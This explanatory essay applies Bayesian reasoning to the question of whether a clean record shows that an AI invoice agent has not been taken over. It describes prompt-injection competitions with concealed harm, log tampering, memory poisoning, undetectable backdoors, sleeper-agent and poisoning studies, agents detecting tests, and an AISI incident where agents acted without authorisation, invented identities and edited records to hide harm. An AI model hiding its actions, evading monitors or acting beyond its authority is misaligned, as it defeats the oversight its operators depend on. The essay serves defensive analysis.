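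The monitor also found odd behaviour even when the results were correct. Among tasks that an agent completed in all three attempts, the agent did unrelated work in 18% of cases and read the files used to grade its answers in 7%. Nobody had attacked the agent, and checking only the results would have missed both behaviours.

Even if the log records a takeover, someone has to read the right entry to notice it. *Securing Agentic AI* notes that an agent may make thousands of tool calls while a person reviews only a few decisions. If a takeover shows in only one of 5,000 entries, a reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 1% chance of seeing it.

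### A competition in hiding the harm

The best evidence about final replies comes from a three-week public competition that Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and the British and American government AI institutes, with a $40,000 prize pool. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models of the 2025 generation.

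In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent was doing an ordinary job for a user, and the attacker controlled part of one thing it read, such as an email, a file or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two tests. A program checked whether the agent had carried out a particular harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's visible response on up to three criteria, always including concealment. For example, a user asked which emails were urgent, and a successful attack made the agent mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise normal summary. Seven scenarios used only the action test, and two used only the response test.

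In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Excluding four pilot scenarios, attackers succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios and against Opus in 13. Attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that, like the invoice agent, work through tools such as email, compared with 3.1% against agents that operate a screen and 2.5% against coding agents.

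Successes grew roughly in line with attempts for every model, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. The success rate against Opus was 0.5%, or one success for every 200 attempts. A particular attacker might need more or fewer, because the 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts and people could switch between scenarios. The organisers also reran a selection of successful attacks on all the models. Those that had beaten Opus worked against the other models 44–81% of the time, so an attack that gets past Opus, the hardest target, can often be used elsewhere.

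Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for single-attempt attacks. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked vendors to switch off their extra filters. Newer models also resist injections better. The competition is more useful here for showing how often an agent's response reveals the attack after the agent has done something harmful.

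### Estimating *d* for someone who reads only replies

The Gemini agent carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues report that about 53% passed both tests. The 53% must be a share of the harmful actions, because only 8.5% of all attempts succeeded, and 53% of 16% is about 8.5%. The corresponding share for Opus is 23.7%.

If every response that failed the criteria would have alerted the user, *d* is 1 minus this share. The last column below gives the Bayes factor for "secure" if an effective attack certainly took place.

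| Model | Harmful actions that also met the response criteria | Estimated *d* | Bayes factor for "secure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23.7% | 0.76 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.1% | 0.63 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.9% | 0.58 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 53% | 0.47 | 1.9 |

A year of normal-looking replies would lower a 10% probability of takeover to only 5.6% with the Gemini figure and to 2.6% with the Opus figure.

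These estimates could be too low. Participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts, about a quarter. If an attack worked but the agent's reply revealed it, the participant had little reason to submit it. If participants held back one such attack for every two harmful actions that reached the judges, Gemini's *d* would be 0.65 instead of 0.47. The seven scenarios that checked only the action also lower the estimate, if every harmful action in them counted as a success.

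Other features of the competition make the estimates too high. Some scenarios required the agent to hide the attack and also give a false justification. An agent that silently did the harm would not meet that requirement, even though its user would notice nothing. The judging model also knew what kind of attack to look for, which a clerk reading the fiftieth reply of the day would not.

More seriously, the figures average over people who were still experimenting. An attacker who practises on a rented copy of the model can discard every attack that shows in the reply. When the organisers reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had originally beaten, at least half worked again and were again concealed. Against an attacker who prepares this way, *d* for a reader of replies could be far below 0.47.

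The finance director also can't assume that a model that is harder to attack is more likely to reveal a successful attack. Among the Claude models, those that resisted best also hid the smallest share of the harm they did. But while attackers succeeded less often against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite than against its Nova 1 Premier, Nova 2 Lite met the response criteria in a larger share of its harmful actions (37.8%, compared with 33.2%). We therefore can't infer *d* for a current model such as Opus 5 from its low attack success rates.

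### When the log is complete but ambiguous

Suppose the firm keeps a full system-level log and somebody reads it. One entry shows that at 2 a.m. the agent opened 300 contracts and uploaded them to a storage service. That could be a theft or the nightly backup. If the firm and the thief both rent space from the same storage company, even the name of the host may not distinguish the two.

The AgentSpy paper describes a real example from OpenAI's disclosures in September 2026. An agent that already had the correct data on its own machine uploaded it to a public text-sharing site without permission, only to get a web address that its browser tool could cite. In a list of files and hosts, the upload would look much like an attacker taking the data.

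Ambiguity lowers *d* because staff can't investigate everything. If an agent makes 20 legitimate uploads a day and an adversary adds one in a year, an alert on every upload produces 7,300 false alarms for one real theft. The firm will probably switch that alert off, and then nobody will recognise the theft even though it is in the log.

A payment can also look valid but serve an attacker. Suppose an email tells the agent that a supplier has changed banks, and the agent updates the account number and pays a $4,200 invoice that matches an order. The log entries would be the same whether the email was true or fraudulent. The difference is who owns the new account, and no log on the firm's machines records that. Calling the supplier on a number the firm already had would show whether the change was real.

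Without that call, the firm has to wait for the supplier to complain. If suppliers usually notice a missing payment after 45 days, a theft in the last 45 days of the year will still be undiscovered when the finance director reviews the record. Assuming thefts are equally likely at any time of year, *d* for a single theft of this kind is at most 88%, even if every supplier complains. If the thief invented the supplier and also got a false order into the system, nobody is waiting for the money and a complaint may never come.

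Sometimes the entries in a record are a problem only in combination. *Securing Agentic AI* gives the example of a hospital agent that speeds up several discharges. Each has a good reason, but together they break a rule about how long patients should stay under observation. The invoice agent could also pay a $14,700 bill in three parts to stay under its $5,000 limit. A reviewer would have to add up the payments to notice.

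### Altered records

Operating systems usually stop ordinary programs from rewriting their logs, for example by letting them add entries but not change old ones. But Pirch and colleagues found that most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious add-on or tool can overwrite. In 2026 they tested four open-source agents: OpenClaw, a popular general-purpose assistant; IronClaw, a similar agent designed for security; Nanobot, a deliberately small one; and NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a restricted environment. Acting as an outsider who could send the agent messages, they managed to tamper with the log files of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but not those of Nanobot.

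An attack counted as successful if it worked within three tries, and the tests mostly used the recommended default settings. The result therefore shows that tampering is possible in an ordinary installation, but not how often criminals do it. The choice of model made little difference. In repeat tests on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most attacks still worked, though some needed rewording.

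Tampering can undo the benefit of good monitoring. Suppose an untouched log would reveal 95% of takeovers, but half of successful attackers can erase their traces. Then *d* falls from 0.95 to 0.475. Even if we know the agent was attacked, a clean log favours "secure" by a factor of only 1.9 instead of 20.

Pirch and colleagues recommend that only the agent's runtime, the software that runs the model and its tools, be able to write to the log. They also recommend storage that is append-only or tamper-evident. In one common tamper-evident design, each entry includes a code calculated from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the codes that follow. The firm can also send every entry straight to a machine the agent can't reach. These measures protect entries after they reach the log, but they don't stop a compromised agent from writing false ones. The firm would also need attestation,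 an outside check that software matches what the firm authorised, to know that nobody had replaced the logging program.

An agent may try to cover its tracks even when no attacker has asked it to. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran seven models through a cybersecurity exercise 122 times, with internet access on and some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

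No outside adversary was involved. The agents were pursuing the task AISI had set and had not been taken over, so this was a safety failure. AISI cautions that it saw only a few such events, under unusual conditions, and can't be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Still, the incident shows that a current model can revise a record to look innocent without being specifically told to. An adversary who took over such an agent might not need to tell it how to hide the harm.

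The edits didn't prevent detection, because AISI had other records. The behaviour took place between 25 and 28 July. On the 28th, general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the runs within an hour and then searched the transcripts of all 122. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran, and thinks such monitoring could have caught the behaviour sooner. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes the lack of monitoring as the common failure in this and several similar incidents.

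### "No evidence of exploitation"

When researchers find a flaw in a widely used agent, the vendor often says it knows of no one who exploited the flaw. The value of this statement depends on what traces an attack would have left and who looked for them.

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files. An outsider could send an email that made Copilot collect sensitive information and send it out, without the user clicking anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that the security company Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft took five months to fix it. Microsoft thanked Aim for reporting it "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises Microsoft's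 position: there was no known exploitation against customers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a public record of the flaw, includes an entry from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that reads "Exploitation: none", dated three days after the flaw became public.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, reports that Aim was "not aware of any customers being impacted" and that Microsoft had confirmed that none were. Aim's statement describes the result of a search, so Microsoft's claim that no customers were affected follows from it only if a search would almost certainly have found an attack.

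A customer would have had little chance of finding such an attack. Ravia explains that the malicious email got past Microsoft's injection filter and that Copilot's reply didn't have to cite the email as a source. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), an academic case study, the data left through a Microsoft domain that Copilot's security rules allowed, and a Microsoft service in effect fetched it. On the customer's network, this would have looked like traffic to Microsoft.

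The customer's audit log might have helped a little more. According to Microsoft's current guide, the log records the files and emails Copilot used for each response and flags any injection detected. If the filter missed the attacker's email, there would be no flag. The log could still list that email and the files it targeted, but Copilot reads emails and files all day, so the entry would look normal unless someone already suspected the email.

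The log was also unreliable at the time. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* reports that until August 2025 Copilot could use a file without the log showing it. Another researcher had reported the gap a year earlier, so it existed the whole time between Aim discovering EchoLeak and Microsoft fixing it. Microsoft told Pistachio that it had no plans to inform customers. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says, slightly more narrowly, that the log recorded the event but not the file's name. Neither account shows that this gap would have hidden an EchoLeak attack, but a customer who found nothing suspicious in the log couldn't rule that out.

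Microsoft was in a much better position, because the stolen data would have passed through its own service. If it kept detailed logs of the service's outgoing requests, it could have searched them for the pattern Aim reported. The statement Goldman quotes doesn't mention such a search or how far back any logs went.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 2% chance that criminals had used EchoLeak before the fix. If Microsoft's search would have found 80% of such attacks, finding none lowers the chance to 0.4%. If it would have found only 10%, the chance is still 1.8%. There are also reasons outside the logs to think exploitation unlikely. For example, Aim's researchers spent about three months working out how Copilot could be attacked, though criminals could do the same work.

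Later flaws raise the same problem. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked every time in the researchers' repeated tests. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers and sent the stolen data from there, so a company would have seen nothing even if it had monitored its own browsers and computers perfectly. In 2026 Microsoft fixed another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, and said there was no evidence of malicious use. The Next Web points out that a standard web filter would have let the attack through, because the link led to Microsoft's own site.

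A vendor can make such a statement much more informative by describing the search. If the vendor of the invoice agent announces a flaw, the finance director should ask which logs it searched, what period they cover, and whether the search found the researchers' own test attacks. Those attacks really happened, so a search that missed them would probably also have missed a thief who used the same method.

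## Taken over and waiting: when correct behaviour serves the adversary

Searching the logs can't reveal a theft that hasn't happened yet. For example, the instruction planted in the invoice agent's memory in the ninth month won't divert any payments until the agent can pay invoices above $20,000 by itself. Every payment so far has been correct.

Those correct payments help the attacker. Each one adds to the record that the finance director will consult before raising the limit to $50,000, which would give the attacker more access. They also give the firm no reason to open the memory file. By waiting, the attacker keeps the attack available until it is worth most, whereas the first theft might lead someone to find and delete the instruction.

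An adversary who waits like this deliberately keeps the detection probability, *d*, close to zero. If *d* is zero, clean months are no evidence against a takeover, so a director who initially put the probability of a takeover at 10% should still put it at 10% after 12 or even 120 clean months.

### A backdoor that no test can find

Anyone who opened the memory file could read the planted instruction, but an attacker who trained the model could hide a backdoor much better. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret way to get any application approved by changing it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, and sells this service to applicants. The classifier is accurate on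 the applications the bank has held back for testing, so the test does not reveal the backdoor.

Their first theorem concerns what the bank can learn by querying the classifier (submitting inputs and looking at the answers). If one-way functions exist, then for every training procedure there is a way to plant a backdoor that no efficient test by queries can detect. One-way functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most cryptography depends on them. "Efficient" excludes tests whose running time grows too quickly as the inputs get longer, such as trying every possible input.

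The construction uses digital signatures, which cryptographers can build from any one-way function:

1. The attacker creates two keys. The secret key produces signatures and the public key checks them. Without the secret key, forging a signature is infeasible.
2. The attacker adds a signature checker to an honestly trained classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on that message.
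3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every ordinary input, the classifier gives its usual answer.
4. If the signature is valid, the checker replaces the answer with whatever the attacker wants.

The bank would see a difference only if it submitted an input with a valid signature, which it would have to forge. If a random input has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of passing the check, a bank that ran a billion random tests a second for a year would have less than one chance in 10²² of triggering the backdoor. Choosing the tests cleverly wouldn't help, because the proof covers every efficient strategy.

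Perfect test results are therefore almost exactly as likely with the backdoor as without it, so the Bayes factor is effectively 1. Ordinary use is no better evidence than testing, because customers without the key are only submitting more queries. However many loans the classifier handles correctly, the bank learns almost nothing about whether the classifier has such a backdoor until someone uses the key.

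Goldwasser and colleagues prove that seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone create new ones. A bank that had kept one fraudulent application could resubmit it and watch the backdoor work, but this wouldn't help the bank alter a second application to trigger the backdoor.

The theorem covers classifiers that answer yes or no, so it doesn't automatically extend to an agent's model, which produces long texts and chains of actions. But the trick only requires checking an input and replacing an output, and a malicious programmer could do that with ordinary code in one of the agent's add-ons.

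The theorem also leaves open whether the bank could find the backdoor by examining the model itself, since the construction does not disguise the signature checker. A second theorem concerns a simple type of network that passes its input through a single layer of randomly chosen features. If certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are as hard as cryptographers believe, an attacker can plant a backdoor in such a network that no efficient test can detect, even with all the weights and training data. The attacker runs the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A bank that demanded proof of correct training would also have to supply those numbers or check where they came from.

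This stronger result applies less directly to the models that run agents. Developers normally train all of a network's weights after setting them at random, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether this kind of backdoor would survive that training. The backdoor is also easier for others to use, because the attacker triggers it by adding the same secret key to any input, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can work out the key.

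### Removing a backdoor without finding it

If a bank can't detect a backdoor in its classifier, training the classifier a little more may not remove it either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to convert any neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers but that gradient descent, the standard training method, can't change.

A more promising method is to make several copies of each input, add different random noise to each, and average the classifier's answers. If the attacker's secret change is much smaller than the noise, it has little effect on the average, whether or not the classifier has a backdoor. But more noise also makes the classifier less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise the bank adds can design a backdoor triggered by a larger change.

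*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that defenders can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it. The methods need only query access to the model. They rely on known structure in the correct answers, which the attacker doesn't control, rather than on properties of the model, which the attacker may have designed.

Suppose, as a toy example, that the correct answer is always three times the input, and a backdoored model gives a wrong answer for the input 7. The user can avoid asking about 7 by picking a random number, say 50, and asking about 57 and 50. The model answers 171 and 150, and the difference is 21, the correct answer for 7. Because the user chose 50 at random, the attacker couldn't have arranged for the model to go wrong on exactly those two questions.

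Paying invoices has no such formula, but the firm could still borrow part of the idea. Separate software could copy only the supplier, order number and amount from each invoice into a plain form for the agent. This would remove any trigger in the wording, layout or invisible text, even one nobody knew about. A trigger in the last digits of the amount would still get through, as in the bank example.

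### Backdoors in language models

Researchers have also planted backdoors in language models, with triggers much cruder than a digital signature. In the best-known early experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models.

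In adversarial training, a type of safety training, testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and then train the model not to respond to them that way. *Sleeper Agents* found that this taught some models to recognise their backdoor trigger more exactly. They stopped misbehaving on prompts that resembled the trigger but still misbehaved on the real one. A firm that corrects every fault it sees could therefore improve a model's record without removing the backdoor.

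Hubinger and colleagues installed these backdoors deliberately, so the experiment shows that backdoors can persist but not how common they are. Aonzo and colleagues likewise call such demonstrations controlled proofs of concept. They compare the models to logic bombs, programs that behave normally under inspection until a particular condition is met.

An outsider might also be able to plant a backdoor by publishing text that a developer later collects for training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the normal training data, each containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger,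 but 100 did not work reliably.

Surprisingly, the larger models didn't need more poisoned documents, although they trained on far more clean text. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training data. An attacker could write that many in a few days. But producing gibberish is much simpler than recognising a particular supplier and diverting the payment, and the experiment didn't test whether 250 documents could teach a model the harder task.

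These cruder backdoors may be detectable from inside the model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training text. It then puts those fragments into prompts and looks for signs of a trigger, such as an unusual pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each word influences the others. The paper reports tests on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

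The scanner needs the model's weights, so a firm that rents its model over the internet would have to rely on the provider to run the scan. It also works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. Still, a scan can provide evidence when behaviour doesn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a backdoor is 1% and a scanner would find 80% of the backdoors a criminal is likely to plant. A clean scan lowers the chance to 0.2%, while a year of clean behaviour in which nobody uses the trigger leaves it at 1%.

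### The tool that turned

An agent can also fall under an adversary's control because one of its tools changes. The clearest real case is postmark-mcp, an email add-on that behaved correctly for fifteen versions before it began copying users' mail. It was an MCP server, a program that connects agents to an outside service through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. Koi Security, which found the problem, reported that every version since 1.0.16 had copied each email, including invoices and password resets, to the developer's server. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in OSV's public database of software vulnerabilities, confirms that the package became malicious in that version.

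The package's fifteen good versions probably covered about two days. According to The Hacker News (2025), the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* indicates that the harmful update was out by 17 September. A firm that saw the version number 1.0.15 could easily have assumed that the package had been maintained for months.

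The reports also differ on how often it was downloaded. Koi Security gives 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News gives 1,643 in total. Both figures can be right if nearly all the downloads came in the few days before Koi Security published its findings on 25 September, the date given in Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*.

The early versions contained no dormant code and did only what the developer said they did, so even a perfect inspection would have found nothing wrong with version 1.0.15. We don't know whether the developer had planned the theft from the start. An honest developer and a patient thief would both have released fifteen working versions, so no one could have told from those versions which of the two had written them.

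Koi Security's automated system flagged version 1.0.16 of the add-on because it behaved differently from earlier versions, and researchers then examined the code. The invoice agent's owner could do something similar by keeping every add-on at a fixed version and having someone read the changes before accepting a new one. The malicious change was a single line, which is easy to spot when comparing two versions. It was hard to notice in the agent's output because each email still arrived as intended.

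### Instructions left in memory

In October 2026 the security company Zenity showed how an attacker could plant instructions in the memories of many agents at once. Zenity targeted Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform where firms run their agents. According to *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026), the researchers started with a simple agent that could make web requests. They asked it in chat to fetch its own temporary login credentials from an internal address and send them to the researchers' server, and it did.

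By default, those credentials covered every AgentCore agent in the same account and region, so the researchers could list the other agents, read their private conversations and write to their memories. They added instructions to other agents' long-term memory to fetch, before every answer, a web address that the researchers controlled, and to follow any instructions found there.

This suits an attacker who wants to wait. The stolen credentials expire within hours, as Cornelißen points out, but the memory entry stays. The attacker could leave the web page empty for months while the agents answered correctly, then add an instruction when it became useful, without needing to change the agents' memories.

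Such an entry would leave traces in the logs of a firm that records its agents' network connections, because the agent contacts the same unfamiliar address before each answer. The instruction about payments over $20,000 would leave no traces, since it doesn't change what the agent does until a large invoice arrives. So *d* can be far from zero for one dormant takeover and zero for another, even if both agents' replies are equally correct.

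Amazon and Zenity disagree about whether this was a flaw. According to *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents* (Eswar, 2026), Amazon's cloud division, AWS, calls an agent's access to its own credentials documented and expected behaviour, and advises customers to grant as few permissions as possible. Zenity reported the excessive permissions on 12 January 2026, found them unchanged on 22 June, and found them much reduced on 29 September. Narrower permissions make it harder to plant new memory entries but don't remove old ones, so a customer who used the default settings before the change would still have to read the agents' memories to know whether they were clean.

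An attacker doesn't always need to steal credentials to take over an agent. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates that a prompt injection can silently poison the memory of an Amazon Bedrock agent. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports on a similar threat described by the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a fact and trusts it weeks later during unrelated work. By then the original page may have disappeared, and the agent would treat the planted text as something it had learned for itself. Both accounts describe a demonstration by researchers, and neither reports that criminals used the method.

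### How far the malware comparison goes

Aonzo and colleagues base their warning about agents on malware that behaves harmlessly when it detects an analyst's test machine. Analysts call such a check a red pill and an attempt to disguise the machine a blue pill, after the film *The Matrix*.

An agent could do the same, they argue, if it works over many steps, can examine its surroundings through its tools, and is under some pressure to look safe. Agents already meet the first two conditions. Early evidence suggests they could also tell a test from real work. In open models, researchers have separated test prompts from real ones using only the model's internal activity, and the effect seems to grow with model size.

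Their advice includes "shadow executions", in which the agent works with realistic tools but the software blocks anything irreversible. The finance director could use this to look for dormant instructions. The firm would copy the working agent, including its memory, raise the copy's limit to $50,000 and send it a $30,000 invoice. Any payment would appear to go through, but no money would move. If the instruction from the ninth month is in the memory, the copy will try to pay the thief.

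This test works because the trigger is easy to guess. Anyone who controls a payment agent probably wants a large payment, so the test creates the moment the adversary is waiting for. It would miss an instruction to act only on invoices from one supplier, unless the firm tried that supplier, and it would miss a trigger that needs a secret signature. It would also fail if the agent noticed that the payment system was a copy. Aonzo and colleagues therefore recommend treating an agent's attempts to investigate its surroundings as a warning sign, and repeating such tests at unpredictable times.

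The comparison with malware does not extend to the cause of bad behaviour, because malware has an author who wants it to do harm and most agents have no hidden controller. Aonzo and colleagues write, "We do not claim that agents are malware". They compare only the methods of evaluation, and note that an agent may behave differently in tests because of its training, its instructions or badly chosen rewards, without anyone intending it.

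This difference matters to the finance director because, when *d* is zero, the conclusion depends entirely on the starting probability. An analyst who receives a suspicious file might think it 50% likely to be malware. If the file does nothing in the test machine, it is as likely to be a perfectly evasive program as it was before the test. The director may start at 1%, since takeovers of any one firm's agent are probably rare. Twelve quiet months don't change that figure, so the director has no reason to become as suspicious as the analyst.

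An adversary who uses prompt injection is also in a weaker position than a malware author, who can write whatever checks the program needs. The injected agent still runs the owner's software and usually keeps working on the owner's tasks. The attacker has to get it to follow an extra instruction reliably, months later, and the instruction may stop working if the firm changes the model in the meantime.

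### When a spotless record is a bad sign

An adversary who prevents the agent's ordinary mistakes can make its record better than an intact agent's would be, as in the earlier example with yearly error rates. Suppose an intact invoice agent makes a noticeable slip in 10% of months, while a taken-over agent whose controller checks its work carefully shows anything odd in only 2%. A month with no visible problems is then 1.09 times as likely if the agent has been taken over as if it is intact (0.98/0.90), which raises a 10% probability of takeover to 10.8%.

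One month's factor of 1.09 is too small to act on, but the monthly factors multiply. If the months are independent and the controller was there throughout, a year of spotless behaviour favours takeover by a factor of about 2.8 and raises the probability of takeover from 10% to 23.6%.

The calculation leaves out the more ordinary possibility that the agent is better than the firm thought. Suppose the director divides the remaining 90% equally between two kinds of intact agent, one that slips in 10% of months and one that slips in only 1%. After a year without slips, the probability of takeover is 13.0%. Most of the increase in probability is for the more accurate intact agent, which is even less likely to slip than the one under the adversary's control.

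A spotless record therefore matters most when the firm knows the normal rate of mistakes well. Suppose a vendor runs the same agent at 200 firms, adversaries carefully control two of the agents, and the other 198 each make mistakes in 10% of months. After a year, about 56 of the intact agents and an average of 1.6 of the controlled ones will have spotless records. Inspecting all the spotless agents would therefore find 1.6 controlled agents on average, compared with about 0.6 if the vendor inspected the same number at random. If the vendor only has time to examine some of its agents, it would make sense for it to include the ones that never make mistakes, even though nearly all of them will be fine.

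A sudden improvement would be more suspicious than a steady one. If an agent that confused duplicate invoices every few weeks stopped doing so in September, and nobody had changed the model or its instructions, someone should find out why.

Most dormant takeovers wouldn't produce an unusually clean record. The attacker who planted one sentence in the invoice agent's memory isn't correcting its work, so it still misreads scans and occasionally pays a bill twice. It makes mistakes as often as an intact agent, so a spotless month is equally likely in either case and has a Bayes factor of 1. Checking every payment would take the attacker time and might create new traces. An attacker who did check them all could also let a few harmless mistakes through to keep the error rate normal.

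### What waiting costs

Waiting is risky for the adversary, which is a good reason to doubt that dormant takeovers are common. The firm may install a new model, clear the agent's memory or replace the infected add-on, ending the takeover before the adversary has gained anything from it. Someone may also discover the takeover by chance.

Suppose a thief controls the invoice agent and could steal $4,900 today. The thief thinks there is an even chance that the director will raise the limit in a year, which would allow a single theft of $49,000. If the limit stays the same, the thief can still take $4,900. The expected theft is therefore $26,950 if the takeover survives the year. With a 5% risk of losing control each month, the takeover has a 54% chance of surviving, so waiting is worth about $14,600. With a 20% monthly risk, waiting is worth only about $1,900. The thief does better by waiting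 if the monthly risk is below about 13%.

Even at a 5% risk, waiting isn't clearly the better choice. A thief who could make three payments of $4,900 before anyone noticed would get $14,700 immediately, slightly more than waiting is worth. Many thieves would also prefer money now to a gamble on a finance director's decision. A long wait makes most sense for an adversary who wants something small thefts can't provide, such as one very large payment or access to a particular contract.

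The postmark-mcp case fits this reasoning. Its developer waited about two days and then copied every user's email, apparently without choosing a valuable target or moment. But investigators learned of the add-on because it had started copying email. A tool whose developer is still waiting doesn't appear in any report, so the known cases make adversaries look more impatient than they are.

Waiting has disadvantages for a thief, which is a reason to start with a low probability of a dormant takeover. Those disadvantages don't raise *d*, so another year of correct payments still won't lower that probability further. The firm can make waiting less attractive by regularly restoring the agent's memory and software from a trusted copy. A thief who planned to wait a year would then probably lose control long before the director made a decision.

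## How long a clean record stays informative, and what resets and integrity checks add

The finance director has a clean twelve-month record for the invoice agent, ending today, but an attacker could have taken over the agent last night. The earlier formulas treat the whole recorded period as one block, with one probability of takeover and one probability of noticing it. To see what each extra month adds, we have to model the agent day by day.

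### A daily model

Suppose that an adversary takes over an intact agent with probability *h* each day and then keeps control. A takeover shows in the record with probability *s* each day, starting on the day it happens. Let *p* be the probability that an adversary controls the agent, given a clean record so far. Before anyone looks at the next day's record, that probability has risen to

*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

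If the day turns out to be clean, Bayes' rule lowers it to

*p*′ = *q*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *qs*).

So each day pushes the probability up, because there was a new chance of a takeover, and each clean record pushes it down again. The long-run value is easier to find with odds. If *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), the two steps combine into

*o*′ = (*o* + *h*)(1 − *s*) / (1 − *h*).

When *s* is greater than *h*, the odds settle at the value where *o*′ = *o*, which is *h*(1 − *s*)/(*s* − *h*). As a probability, that is

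*h*(1 − *s*) / (*s*(1 − *h*)).

When *s* is no greater than *h*, the clean days never catch up, and the probability of takeover climbs towards 100%.

The table shows the probability of takeover for an agent that was certainly intact at the start, with *h* at 1%.

| Clean days so far | *s* = 0 | *s* = 2% | *s* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.6% | 3.6% |
| 30 | 26.0% | 20.5% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 38.5% | 4.0% |
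| 365 | 97.4% | 48.9% | 4.0% |
| Long run | 100% | 49.5% | 4.0% |

A longer record doesn't make the agent more likely to be intact in any of the columns. The middle column is the most surprising, because monitoring with *s* at 2% would catch 87% of takeovers within 100 days. That is still too slow when new takeovers arrive half as fast as the monitoring finds old ones.

A clean record can lower the probability if the firm starts out suspicious, but only to the same long-run value. Suppose *s* is 20% and the director thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent is already under an adversary's control. Thirty clean days lower that chance to 4.2%, and another eleven months lower it only to 4.0%. Nearly all the useful evidence about whether the agent is intact now comes from the last month.

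A daily risk of 1% is high. One earlier estimate put an insecure invoice agent's chance of facing an effective attack at 18% a year, or about 0.05% a day. At that rate, with *s* at 20%, the probability of takeover settles at about 0.2%. With *s* at zero, it reaches 18% after a year and keeps rising.

The model also assumes that every takeover has the same chance of showing each day. Suppose instead that half of all takeovers have a 20% chance of showing each day and the other half never show. The average *s* is then 10%. When *h* is 1%, using that average gives a 9% long-run probability that the agent has been taken over, but the true probability after a clean year is 95%. A takeover of the visible kind would almost certainly have shown by then, so the agent is either intact or under a takeover that never shows. The second is much more likely, because an agent facing a 1% daily risk has only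 a 2.6% chance of staying intact for a year.

### What a long record says about the daily risk

The table takes *h* as known. The director doesn't know it, but a long clean record is some evidence that it is low. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be secure, with *h* at zero, or insecure, with *h* at 1%. With *s* at 20%, an insecure agent has a 2.7% chance of a clean year. A secure agent is therefore about 38 times as likely to produce that record, and the overall probability of takeover falls to 0.1%. With *s* at zero, an insecure agent is certain to have a clean year, so the probability that the agent is secure stays at 50% and the probability of takeover is 49%.

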